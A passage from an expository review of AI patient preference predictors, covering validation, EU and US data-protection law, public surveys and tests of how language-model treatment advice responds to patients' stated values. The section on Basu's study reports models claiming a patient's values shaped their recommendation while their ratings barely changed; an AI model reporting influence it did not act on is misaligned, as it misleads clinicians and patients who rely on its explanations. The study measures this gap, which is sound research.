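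Starke's three-model design could be adapted to test properly how well mined data predict patients' choices. Researchers would ask a group of patients what they would want, then hide the answers from the models. One model would get demographic facts, a second would also get the patients' health records, and a third would get their messages and posts as well. A fourth would get the demographic facts and answers to a short questionnaire about values, but no mined data. Existing results suggest the fourth model might predict best, which would mean that a short questionnaire is more useful than years of mined data.

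### Hypothetical choices as the yardstick

Nearly all these tests compare a prediction with what a healthy or at least competent person says about an imagined situation. Earp and colleagues explain that researchers have little alternative, because the patients a predictor is meant for can't confirm its answer. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed her, so what she says afterwards may differ from what she would have said before. Relatives' predictions are hard to check for the same reasons, so hypothetical choices at least allow a fair comparison between relatives and the software.

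This measure also has weaknesses, since an imagined choice may rest on a mistake. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the success of resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers learns the mistake too. It could correctly predict that a man would say yes to resuscitation, and the test would count this as a success, even though he would have said no after talking with a well-informed doctor.

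The question can also be too simple. The Swiss models predicted a yes-or-no answer about resuscitation, but the emergency doctor on Code & Cure points out that the same person might refuse it if they had advanced cancer and accept it after a car accident. Rid and Wendler's more detailed scenarios would avoid this problem.

Earp and colleagues suggest a harder test with people who are close to losing capacity. A predictor would use only data from before the loss, and researchers would compare its prediction with what the patient said shortly beforehand and, where possible, after recovery. People awaiting major surgery might be suitable, because some become delirious afterwards and then recover. The test would be much closer to a real decision, but it would still leave out patients who never regain capacity.

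In *Patient preference predictors revisited* (*Critical Care*, 2025), Ferrario and colleagues argue that predictors must match the decisions clinicians actually face. They describe a "race for Px" in which researchers propose ever more personalized predictors, yet no clinic had adopted one 18 years after the idea first appeared. Decisions in intensive care usually come in stages. Doctors may propose a ventilator for five days, see how the patient responds, and then discuss whether to continue, add dialysis or change the aim to comfort. A patient might accept the first step and refuse a later one, and her answer may depend on how the earlier steps went. A predictor could therefore score well on isolated questions and still be of little help with these later decisions.

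A correct prediction improves care only if someone acts on it. Funer and Hempeler report that some commentators would judge predictors by whether more patients receive care that fits their goals and whether people regret fewer decisions. The surrogates in Thiha's study had an accurate predictor but gained little from it, which is a reason to measure those outcomes directly.

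## Which data the law opens and what patients will permit

Anyone who wants to predict a patient's wishes from her records and messages must first obtain them lawfully. Suppose Nora, 61, is unconscious after a stroke and never wrote an advance directive. Her doctors want to know whether she would accept months on a ventilator for a small chance of recovery, and her husband has to answer on her behalf. Clues to her values might be in the hospital's notes, her family doctor's file, the records of a psychiatrist and an addiction clinic, her public posts, or her messages to her sister. Each source has its own legal rules, which differ between the European Union and the United States.

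### The hospital's own notes

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. Much of the data that would reveal Nora's values is therefore protected. An exception for medical care allows staff bound by professional secrecy to use her health data without her consent when they treat her.

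Di Palma and colleagues report that Italian guidance exempts data use from privacy consent when it is strictly necessary for care, while other uses may need a separate assessment. A doctor who reads Nora's old notes for hints about her wishes is plainly caring for her, unlike a company that copies them to improve its product. A P4 built for Nora alone seems closer to the doctor's use, but that is an argument by analogy. Another exception protects the "vital interests" of people who can't consent. It exists mainly to save lives, so it is an awkward basis for a prediction that may favor letting the patient die.

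The legal limits also depend on how heavily doctors rely on the prediction. The GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and restricts them further when they use sensitive data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts applied this reasoning to hospitals, a prediction that Nora's husband merely considers would probably fall outside the restriction. Treating the prediction as Rid and Wendler's "strong default", which gives way only to compelling reasons, might require Nora's explicit consent in advance or a specific law.

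Italy added its own rules in Law 132 of 2025. According to Di Palma and colleagues, the law gives patients a right to know about the use of AI in their care and leaves the decision to health professionals. It doesn't by itself require a separate consent form for every use of AI.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use a patient's record for treatment without her permission. An outside company can run the software if it signs a contract to protect the data. If state law authorizes Nora's husband to make her medical decisions, HIPAA treats him as her representative and gives him access to most of her record. Privacy law is therefore a fairly small obstacle to using the hospital's own notes. The larger obstacle is that few of the notes mention values, as the audits found.

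### Notes held by other providers

Nora's family doctor may know much more about her. HIPAA lets the doctor send her file to the hospital for treatment without her authorization, though some states have stricter rules. In the EU, access depends on national law and on whether the record systems can exchange files.

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, should make it easier to exchange health data, but it won't generally apply until March 26, 2027. Doctors across the EU should be able to open patient summaries and prescriptions from March 2029, and test results, scans and discharge reports from March 2031. Patients will be able to hide all or part of these data from health professionals, but doctors may still open hidden data when a patient's vital interests require it. Each country may also let people opt out of such access altogether.

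The regulation also covers "secondary use", which includes research and the training of algorithms. Most of those rules apply from March 2029. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason and change their minds later, although countries may make exceptions for some public purposes. Researchers will normally receive anonymous data. If they need to follow individuals, they can work with coded records in a secure system, but they may not try to identify anyone. These rules could support something like the PPP, which learns from many people, but they give nobody a right to assemble Nora's own data into a P4.

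American hospitals can likewise share records for research without patients' permission after removing details that identify them. Identifying details are harder to remove from free text than from structured fields such as date of birth, because a sentence about caring for a disabled brother and running the village choir may identify Nora without naming her. The passages that reveal most about her values are therefore among the hardest to share safely.

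### Psychiatric and addiction records

A psychiatrist may have heard Nora talk about what makes her life worth living. The GDPR puts psychiatric records in the same special category as other health data, but countries can add protections. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the main record and generally needs written authorization to release. Nora's husband has no right to read them, even as her representative. He can sign an authorization, but HIPAA would still allow the therapist to withhold the notes.

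In the United States, stricter rules, known as Part 2, cover addiction records from treatment programs with federal support. Programs had until February 2026 to comply with a revised version, which lets a patient sign one consent for all future uses for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. If Nora signed one, the hospital can probably get her records.

If she didn't, a representative can consent for her under Part 2 only if a court has found that she lacks capacity, and few families go to court in the first days after a stroke. Without that finding, the program's director can consent for her, but only so that the program can collect payment. Part 2 also allows disclosure without consent in a medical emergency, limited to what the emergency requires. Under that exception, the hospital could ask whether Nora takes methadone, because the answer affects her treatment today. It would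 be much harder to justify searching years of counseling notes for her views on dependence.

### Public posts

Anyone can read Nora's public posts, but a hospital that collects and analyzes them is still processing personal data under the GDPR. It needs a legal basis, and also an exception if the posts reveal special category data. The Court of Justice has interpreted that category broadly in three rulings.

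In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian rule that required some officials to publish declarations of interests online. It held that a declaration naming a spouse or partner was sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2023 it applied similar reasoning to Meta's records of visits to websites and apps that relate to a special category, such as dating sites. In October 2024 it ruled that an online order for non-prescription medicines sold only in pharmacies contains health data, even if it is only probable that the buyer intends to take them herself. So a predictor isn't exempt from the ban just because its inputs look harmless. If it infers Nora's religion from her likes to estimate what treatment she would want, it is using data about her religion.

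The GDPR has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the court said that visiting a site or clicking a "like" button isn't enough unless the user has clearly chosen, for example in her settings, to show the information to an unlimited number of people. Nora's open posts about her church may qualify, but posts visible only to friends would not. In another case, from 2024, the court held that Max Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation didn't allow Meta to use other data about his orientation to target advertising. By analogy, the exception may allow use of Nora's post about her faith without allowing use of her browsing history. It is less clear whether the exception covers a conclusion she never published, such as that she would refuse a ventilator.

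A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would tolerate some leftover sensitive data in AI training sets, but it wouldn't help someone who sets out to learn what Nora believed.

American law is looser. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors but not social networks, and it doesn't require anyone to get permission to read a public post. Washington State's My Health My Data Act generally requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent before collecting health data beyond what is necessary for a service the consumer requested. Under the act, health data includes information that an algorithm infers from non-health data. Nevada has a similar law. The Washington law would matter to a start-up that sold preference predictions directly to families, although it excludes information that people have lawfully made public.

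Platforms impose their own limits. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused user data, Facebook banned myPersonality, the app behind the studies of likes. Apps now need Facebook's approval to request a user's likes. X and Reddit ended most free large-scale access in 2023. Since June 2025, X's developer agreement has also barred using its content to train or fine-tune foundation models, roughly the method Earp and colleagues first proposed for building a P4. EU law gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, but only to study risks such as disinformation.

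The easiest lawful way around these limits is for the patient to download her own data. The GDPR gives her a right to a copy, and the large platforms offer download tools in many countries. Nora could have done this in an afternoon while she was well.

### Private messages

Nora's messages to her sister are probably the best evidence and the hardest to get. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies to disclose the contents of messages without the consent of the sender or a recipient. Nearly every state has adopted a version of a model law on when people who manage someone else's affairs can access that person's digital accounts. Under the model law, a person with a power of attorney can obtain the contents of messages only if the document expressly grants that authority. A court-appointed conservator can get a log of who wrote to whom, but can get the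 messages themselves only if the account holder agreed. A document that only names someone to make medical decisions usually doesn't mention email.

The platforms' own tools give access too late. Google lets users choose someone to receive their data after a period of inactivity, but the shortest period is three months. Apple's and Facebook's legacy contacts get access only after the user has died.

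In Germany, the person who may decide whether to stop Nora's ventilator may have no legal right to read her email. Since 2023, spouses have had the right to make medical decisions for each other in an emergency, for up to six months. The law lets Nora's husband see the relevant medical records but has no provision for her email. A court-appointed guardian can decide about her electronic communications only if the court has expressly included them.

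Nora's sister, however, can usually show the doctors the messages that Nora sent her. No company has to unlock an account, and the family sees only what the sister considers relevant. In Marchegiani's example, too, Alice's friend could show the chat about paralysis without any software. But the sister may leave out messages that contradict her own view, which a search of the whole account might find.

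In their 2026 response, Earp and colleagues address some of these privacy concerns by pointing out that open-source language models can run on local computers, so nobody would have to send Nora's messages to an outside company. That reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't give her husband the right to copy the messages or settle what is owed to her sister, who wrote half the conversation.

### Who drops out of the data

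Consent requirements also affect whose data a developer gets. In *Linking social media and medical record data*, Padrez and colleagues (2016) asked patients in an urban American emergency department to share their Facebook or Twitter posts along with their medical records.

| Stage | Patients | Share of those approached |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 5,256 | 100% |
| Agreed to take part | 2,717 | 52% |
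| Had a Facebook or Twitter account | 1,432 | 27% |
| Shared posts and records | 1,008 | 19% |

Among patients with a social media account, 70% agreed to share their data, but a hospital would obtain linked data for only about one patient in five. Those who shared also posted more often and were slightly younger than those who declined, so the sample was even less like the old and very ill patients for whom families most need help.

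In *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that compared patients who allowed researchers to use their records with patients who didn't. The groups often differed in age, sex, race, education, income or health, but not in a consistent direction, so developers can't apply a standard correction for the missing patients.

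A low opt-out rate can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose 40 of 100 patients opt out in a community with good reason to distrust hospitals. Of those 40, 70% would want life support, compared with 40% of the 60 who stay in. That means 52 of the 100 want it, but a model trained on the 60 would predict that most people there refuse it. If the region has 10,000 patients and few others opt out, the overall opt-out rate is tiny and the average prediction looks accurate.

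Special protection for addiction and psychiatric records has a similar effect. If hospitals hold fewer of these records, a model learns less about people with addictions or mental illness, even though incapacity is especially common in psychiatric care. Removing the protection might not improve the data, because some patients would tell their therapists less or avoid treatment. As with unrecorded wishes, the reasons the data are missing may be related to what the patients want.

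### Would people want a predictor?

The most informative survey on this question comes from a large hospital in Washington, DC. Researchers invited 1,955 inpatients and outpatients, of whom 1,169 took part and 1,135 gave usable answers. Respondents imagined that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions, and that their doctors could "look up in a database or computer" what people of the same gender and similar age, education and cultural background would want. The researchers asked how doctors should use this information.

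| Preferred use of the prediction | Share |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family and let them decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family believes the patient would want something else | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family believes that | 7.1% |
| Don't use it | 15.2% |

Of those who answered, 78.9% wanted doctors or relatives to use the prediction in some way. One in six respondents skipped the question, but even if all of them were opposed, about two-thirds of all respondents would still be in favor.

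Support was weaker when people first heard the idea, with only 55.2% calling it a good one. Before answering the question in the table, they read two others, which mentioned that a predictor might spare their family stress and make them more likely to get the treatment they wanted. Some of the later support may come from those prompts. Nobody had built an accurate predictor, so respondents were approving a benefit that researchers had not yet demonstrated.

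Most opponents said they were unique or that their family already knew what they wanted. One objected that being "a Hispanic, Catholic gay man with a low income" didn't mean he wanted what all such men want. A P4 would partly meet that objection, but it would need far more private data than the age and education these patients had in mind.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. They generally thought that surrogates should decide whether and how to use it, whatever the patient would have preferred. Patients may not want surrogates to have that much control. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, only 21.8% of patients in one survey still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't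 know what the patient wants.

Doctors are warier of AI that predicts patients' preferences. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a 2024 survey sent to 200 German anesthesiologists and 200 internists, found that respondents worried about losing sight of the individual and about results that nobody could explain.

None of these surveys asked patients about a program trained on their own emails. Earp and colleagues have studied how accurate a P4 would have to be before patients and relatives would use it, but in April 2026 they described those findings as forthcoming. Broader surveys mainly show that people want to be asked. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about AI in their healthcare, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used it, and 63% wanted more say.

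### Which data would people allow?

Willingness to share depends on the kind of data. Healthcare Management's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* reports a Health Foundation survey of more than 7,000 people aged 16 and over, in which three-quarters supported sharing at least some of their health data to develop AI for Britain's National Health Service. For particular kinds, 58% would share which medicines they take, 57% their long-term illnesses, 47% smartphone data such as sleep, and 44% information about sexual health. People who agree to help develop AI for the whole health service haven't necessarily agreed to let a hospital read their messages to decide about their own life support, though some may find the second use easier to accept because it is meant to benefit them.

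The closest evidence on inferring personal facts from records comes from Canada. Davis, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data*, interviewed 195 people in four provinces. They asked how participants would feel if software worked out their social circumstances, such as housing or income, from their medical records instead of staff asking them directly. Most saw benefits, such as patients not having to repeat their story to every new professional. Some thought it would help people who find it hard to speak about trauma or who face a language barrier.

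Participants also called consent and strong safeguards critical, and some feared losing the human side of care. Davis and colleagues chose participants for their diversity and didn't measure how common each view was. They interviewed people only in English, so they couldn't hear from many of those whom the software might help overcome a language barrier.

De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, a study of AI re-creations of dead people, suggests how much prior consent can matter. In the study, 58% of respondents found such a re-creation acceptable if the person had agreed to it beforehand, and 3% if the person had refused. About 40% rejected digital re-creation even with consent. Imitating the dead for company differs from choosing a treatment, but both involve using a person's data when she can no longer object.

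### Whose permission counts?

Earp and colleagues would prefer to have the patient's own permission before she loses capacity, but would otherwise accept her surrogate's. They also want developers to respect refusals, such as a request to leave out social media or posts more than ten years old. If the patient gave no consent in advance, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* lists four options for developers: asking the surrogate or next of kin, using only public information that data protection law doesn't restrict, going ahead without consent, or not building the P4. Earp and colleagues don't choose among these, but they say developers should at first follow local law and ethical standards.

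Local law rules out more than the list suggests. Under the GDPR, public posts are still personal data, so the second option leaves very little to use in Europe. Asking the surrogate works for most medical records but often fails for private messages, because the surrogate may have no authority over them. Public posts in the United States are the easiest material to use legally, but they are also what Nora wrote for the widest audience.

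The strongest institutional objection comes from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society of anesthesia and intensive care specialists. *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) presents the committee's response to an American proposal by Brender, Smith and Block. They suggested that when patients left no directive and nobody could reliably report their wishes, AI could search recorded doctor-patient conversations for end-of-life preferences or build a "social portrait" from purchases and social media. The committee concluded that the proposal "should be rejected in its current form".

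Some of its objections apply mainly to recording conversations, and less to using notes that doctors already keep. A patient who knows that strangers may later review every conversation might speak less freely, and a transcript leaves out pauses, tone and facial expressions. A program might also discount the one conversation in which she finally made a clear request, because it differed from all the others. These are good reasons to record only with explicit consent and to show relatives the original passage.

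The committee also asks whom to believe if the social portrait contradicts the family, and fears that the portrait could overturn relatives' convictions when they are most vulnerable. This is a serious problem for Nora's husband, but less serious in the cases Brender and colleagues had in mind, where no relative can give a reliable account. For those patients, the committee offers little beyond more time and better conversations, and an unconscious patient can't take part in a conversation. The committee does call its position provisional and leaves room for later tools that support the relationship between doctors, patients and families.

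Di Palma and colleagues summarize the SIAARTI warning as a rule that digital traces and recorded conversations can't automatically count as an expressed wish. The word "automatically" means that a message in which Nora plainly told her sister what she wanted could still count, but a forecast based on her likes could not. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, a 2026 conference abstract, makes the same distinction, arguing that predictions "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship".

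Advance permission would solve most of the legal problems in Nora's case. She could sign a consent for her addiction records, cover her messages in a power of attorney, download her posts and name the sources she wants left out. But somebody would have to raise the subject while she was well and explain that doctors might one day use these data to decide about life support, and that person could use the same appointment to ask her what she would want.

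## How AI treatment advice responds to values it is told

Even if someone asks Nora what she would want and her doctors give her answer to a program that recommends treatments, the answer helps her only if it changes the recommendation in the right direction and by enough. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens, and early results are mixed.

### How a value sets a threshold

A recommendation combines the chance of each outcome with a judgment of how good or bad that outcome is. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace the distinction between the two to the medical decision analysis of the 1950s, which called the judgments "utilities". Utilities have to come from somebody's values, even when a scan has improved the estimates of the probabilities.

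The simplest example is a disease that the patient may or may not have. Let *p* be the probability that she has it, *B* the benefit of treating her if she does, and *H* the harm of treating her if she doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating makes sense. It depends only on how bad the patient considers one error relative to the other.

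In a hypothetical case, two women each have a thyroid lump with a 30% chance of being cancer. They can have it removed now or wait for another scan. Maria's mother died of a cancer that doctors found late, and Maria thinks leaving a cancer in place would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Her threshold, the risk above which surgery fits her values, is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Joan sings for a living, and the operation could damage her voice. She thinks the two errors would be equally bad, so her threshold is 50%. A 30% risk favors surgery for Maria and waiting for Joan. A program with a fixed threshold of 20% would recommend surgery to both, which would be wrong for Joan even though its risk estimate was correct.

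In 2022, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues proposed that patients complete a short survey before the examination. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) gives a sample question, which asks whether the patient would rather risk surgical complications for a harmless tumour than miss a cancer. The patient's answers would help set the probability of cancer above which a program recommends follow-up. In the article's example, this threshold is normally 80%. It might rise to 90% for a patient who dislikes treatment, and it would fall for one who most fears a missed cancer.

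According to the formula, a threshold of 80% makes sense only for someone who thinks unnecessary follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and 90% only for someone who thinks it is nine times as bad. Few patients would agree with either. These thresholds are only examples, but they show how easily a programmer could build in a value judgment that most patients would reject if it were spelled out.

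Creel and colleagues would have the program report the probability to the doctor, who would then take the patient's attitudes into account. The program would not apply the threshold alone. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University had rejected versions that left the doctor out. Somebody must still turn "I strongly agree" into a ratio such as nine to one, which the survey item doesn't supply. The program's output must also be a true probability, and Di Palma and colleagues warn that a score of 0.82 doesn't necessarily mean an 82% chance.

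### Thirteen statements and four models

Language models have no visible threshold to adjust, so doctors describe the patient's values in words. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how much these descriptions change the models' advice. It tested four models on two cases drawn from the notes of American Medicaid patients, one about a person on chemotherapy and the other about a person with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

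Each case ended with one of 13 statements. In one, the patient had expressed no preference. The other 12 formed six opposing pairs. In one pair, the patient either put quality of life before length of life or wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects. The other pairs concerned risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and how much say the patient wanted. Basu instructed the models to take stated preferences into account and to rate how aggressive their advice was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). For eight statements, he had decided beforehand which way the rating should move.

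| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

All four models responded to some values. Wanting to live as long as possible and being willing to take risks had the largest effects, about 1.4 points each on average. When Claude's and Gemini's ratings did not move in the expected direction, they did not change at all. For example, Gemini gave the same rating for a patient who put quality of life first as for one who stated no values, but raised it by two points for a patient who wanted a longer life.

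Some of this imbalance comes from the scale. A model whose default rating is 2 can rise by three points but fall by only one, and its default advice may already suit a patient who wants gentle treatment. Larger changes also aren't always better. DeepSeek's rating moved by 1.5 points when the patient only asked to hear all the options, which is no reason to treat the illness more or less aggressively. Some of Basu's expected directions are debatable too. A patient who says cost doesn't matter needn't receive more aggressive care if cost wasn't limiting the model's default advice.

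The models' reports about themselves varied much less. All four reported acknowledging the patient's value in every case that stated one. Three also reported in every such case that it had influenced the recommendation, and DeepSeek did so in 95% of them. Yet the average change in rating was between 0.5 and 1.1 points out of a possible four, or 13% to 27%. (Basu gives 3% to 7%, which appears to be an error.) GPT-5.2's rating didn't change at all for some statements it reported acknowledging.

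Maria's case shows how a program can adjust to a patient's values too little to help her. Suppose its default threshold for surgery is 50%, and her story about her mother lowers it to 40%. Her risk is 30%, so the program still recommends waiting, although her own threshold of 10% calls for surgery. Its explanation may mention her mother sympathetically, and a doctor who reads only the explanation would think the program had taken her values into account.

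Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the chest-discomfort case.

| Added instruction | Average change | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.58 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| State your own default leanings first | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Say what you would advise if the values were the opposite | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
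| Follow worked examples | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second pass check the advice against the values | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |

The best results were one more correct direction out of eight, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The second-pass check could not have improved the recommendations, because Basu recorded the criticism without sending it back to the model for revision, so that idea remains untested. Making the model list the patient's values didn't help.

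This pilot study used only two cases, with one run per statement. The models also graded their own advice, and no clinician checked the grades. A model could have made its advice gentler in wording or substance and still rated it 3. If so, the gap between acknowledging a patient's values and acting on them would be smaller than it looks. Basu ran the tests in February 2026, and later versions may respond differently. The study is more useful as a method than as a ranking of products, since a hospital could repeat it on its own software with its own cases and ask doctors to grade the advice.

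In an earlier experiment, described in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues in 2024 invented 50 incapacitated patients who needed urgent decisions and wrote five value profiles for each. The profiles were numerical rankings, questionnaire answers or short narratives. A large language model correctly identified the treatment under consideration in 44 of the 50 scenarios. Three experts gave its recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values.

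Those models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The experts gave the highest ratings when the values were presented as short narratives, which suggests that patients don't have to turn their values into numbers for a language model to use them. But the narratives were clean and written for the purpose, unlike the notes in a real chart.

### When nobody states a value

A program that isn't given a patient's values still has to weigh benefits against harms, so it uses the weighting from its training and instructions. For Basu's patient with chest discomfort, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2. A hospital's choice of product may therefore make care more or less aggressive for every patient who isn't asked about their values.

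The instructions can change the weighting too. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a healthy 14-year-old boy who was short for his age and might receive growth hormone. They told it to respond as the boy's doctor, as his insurance company and as his parents. Basu notes that its assessments of risk and benefit differed with the role, although the medical facts were the same. A hospital or insurer may write such instructions, and the patient and doctor might not see them.

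A group at a symposium on responsible medical AI has proposed labels that would disclose these leanings, the way food labels list nutrients. Basu's results suggest one overall figure would be too crude, because GPT-5.2's default was a point more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (May 2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues reported a broader audit of 12 models. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. The options set four principles of medical ethics against one another: autonomy (following the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing what is good for the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone affected). Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians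 answered once.

In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. The models were consistent even where the physicians were divided, so a patient who asked the same model again would seldom learn that a good doctor might have advised the opposite. However, in their written explanations, the models usually discussed the principles on both sides before choosing an option.

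To work out each model's priorities, Chandak and colleagues labeled every option by whether it promoted, violated or didn't affect each principle. They then found the four weights that best accounted for the model's choices. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and the other does the reverse. With *w* standing for the weight of each principle, the formula gives

log-odds of following the patient's wishes = 2 × (w_autonomy − w_nonmaleficence).

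The model follows the patient's wishes 73% of the time if autonomy's weight is higher by 0.5 (log-odds of 1), and 27% of the time if it is lower by 0.5.

The audit converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44%. Eight models fell within the range of individual physicians, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were outliers at only 6% to 13%. The conversion makes moderate differences look large. In the example, a lead of 0.5 gives autonomy almost seven times the share of nonmaleficence, but the model follows the patient's wishes only 73% of the time. The outliers therefore gave less weight to patients' wishes than the physicians did, but their shares exaggerate how much less often they followed those wishes.

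The exact rankings also depend on who labels the options. When other physicians relabeled them, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, though the models that differed most from the physicians were mostly the same. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and their priorities may not match patients' priorities.

These dilemmas state what the patient or surrogate wants, so the audit is also relevant to advice based on prompts that include the patient's wishes. The model's own priorities still determine how much those wishes count. In a further test of three models, Chandak and colleagues reversed the sentences stating the values in each dilemma, and 23% of the recommendations changed. Rewording those sentences without altering their meaning changed fewer than 9%, and rerunning the test changed 3%. The models were thus responding to the content, but most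 recommendations did not change when the values were reversed. Some should have stayed the same, since a serious danger can outweigh a patient's wish whatever that wish is, but it is hard to say how many.

### Ways of asking

A program can use a patient's values only if someone has identified them, and the methods of asking about them require very different things of patients. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (2025) compares five methods in a German online survey. Participants imagined having a severe, progressive disease with three possible treatments, which differed in effectiveness, side effects and how patients took them.

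| Method | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Direct weighting | Divides 100 points among the features |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and least important feature in a small set |
| PAPRIKA | Chooses between two treatments that differ in two features |
| Time trade-off | Says how many years in full health would equal ten years on a treatment |
| Standard gamble | Says what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of full health |

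Each method produces numbers that a program can use. If someone considers eight years in full health as good as ten years on a treatment, life on that treatment gets a value of 0.8. PAPRIKA calculates weights from a series of choices. If a man prefers a highly effective monthly infusion to a moderately effective daily pill, the extra effectiveness must matter more to him than the convenience of the pill. Each choice adds an inequality like this one, and the software searches for weights that satisfy them all.

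Participants rated PAPRIKA best on five of the six statements about each method. They found direct weighting and best-worst scaling easy but too restrictive, and a few found the time trade-off and the standard gamble too theoretical or distressing. Most (82%) could imagine using at least one method for a real decision, though several said they would still want to discuss the result with a doctor.

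Only 123 of the 258 people who began the survey finished it, and they were an unusually capable group. Sixty percent of them had a university degree, and just two were over 75. People in poor health were more likely to find the methods too complex. The survey also measured which methods participants liked, and didn't check whether PAPRIKA captured their preferences more accurately. A simple method may be good enough for patients facing a real decision. *Patient preferences as human factors for health data recommender systems* describes an app for orthopaedic patients that uses direct weighting. Users found the app simple and helpful for telling clinicians what they wanted.

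These exercises suit a decision that the patient already faces. Advance care planning is harder because it has to cover decisions that may never arise, but digital tools can help in part. Funer and Hempeler describe websites such as PREPARE for Your Care, which helps people explore their values, talk to relatives and write down their wishes. The DiAD app simulates future states of health so that users can consider how they would feel about living in them. Language models could explain these topics in simpler words and answer questions as they come up. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* comes from a project designing a planning platform for people with mild to moderate dementia, who can still take part in planning but may not be able to later.

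The record of such tools is mixed. According to Funer and Hempeler, one review found that users of web-based programs were satisfied, knew more about planning and documented more of their wishes. But another review found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope", and many planning initiatives have suffered from shallow reflection and poor timing. AI chatbots could also steer people towards particular wordings or give them false information. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* also warns that patients may click through an AI-led consent process as they do through a website's terms and conditions.

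A nurse or an app might ask a patient the same two or three questions every few months, such as whether living longer or living more comfortably matters more at the moment. Each round would take less effort than a single long exercise, and repeating the questions would reveal changes that the long exercise misses. Repetition would also reduce noise. If a person with a settled view gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If a patient is truly undecided, her answers would show that over time, which her doctors also need to know. However, brief questions can't explore trade-offs in depth, and seriously ill people may tire of them or find them upsetting. Brief questions have also been tested less than the longer methods.

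Di Palma and colleagues report on a 2025 scoping review of 67 studies that used AI to measure or predict patients' values and preferences. The technical results were promising, but few systems had been tested in real-world settings, and the data often represented patients poorly. Many predicted preferences for the benefit of clinicians or health services, and few helped patients understand their own priorities. The personalized patient preference predictor (P4) trained on people's responses to dilemmas could be an exception.

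### Judging advice by whether the choice fits

Whichever method supplies the values, a hospital needs to know whether patients end up with treatments that suit them. Value-congruence, which Debrabander and Mertes proposed for Watson, could measure this. Basu's measure covers only the advice, but a patient may ignore good advice, or a doctor may correct bad advice before it does harm.

Suppose an interviewer asks 100 men with localized prostate cancer about their values and finds that monitoring would suit 60 of them and surgery would suit 40. One program ranks treatments by freedom from disease, which was McDougall's complaint about Watson, and recommends surgery to everyone. If the men follow its advice, 40 of them get the treatment that suits their values. A second program acknowledges every man's values but changes its advice from surgery to monitoring for only 15 of the 60, so 55 men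 get the treatment that suits them. A third changes its advice for 50 of the 60, so 90 men do.

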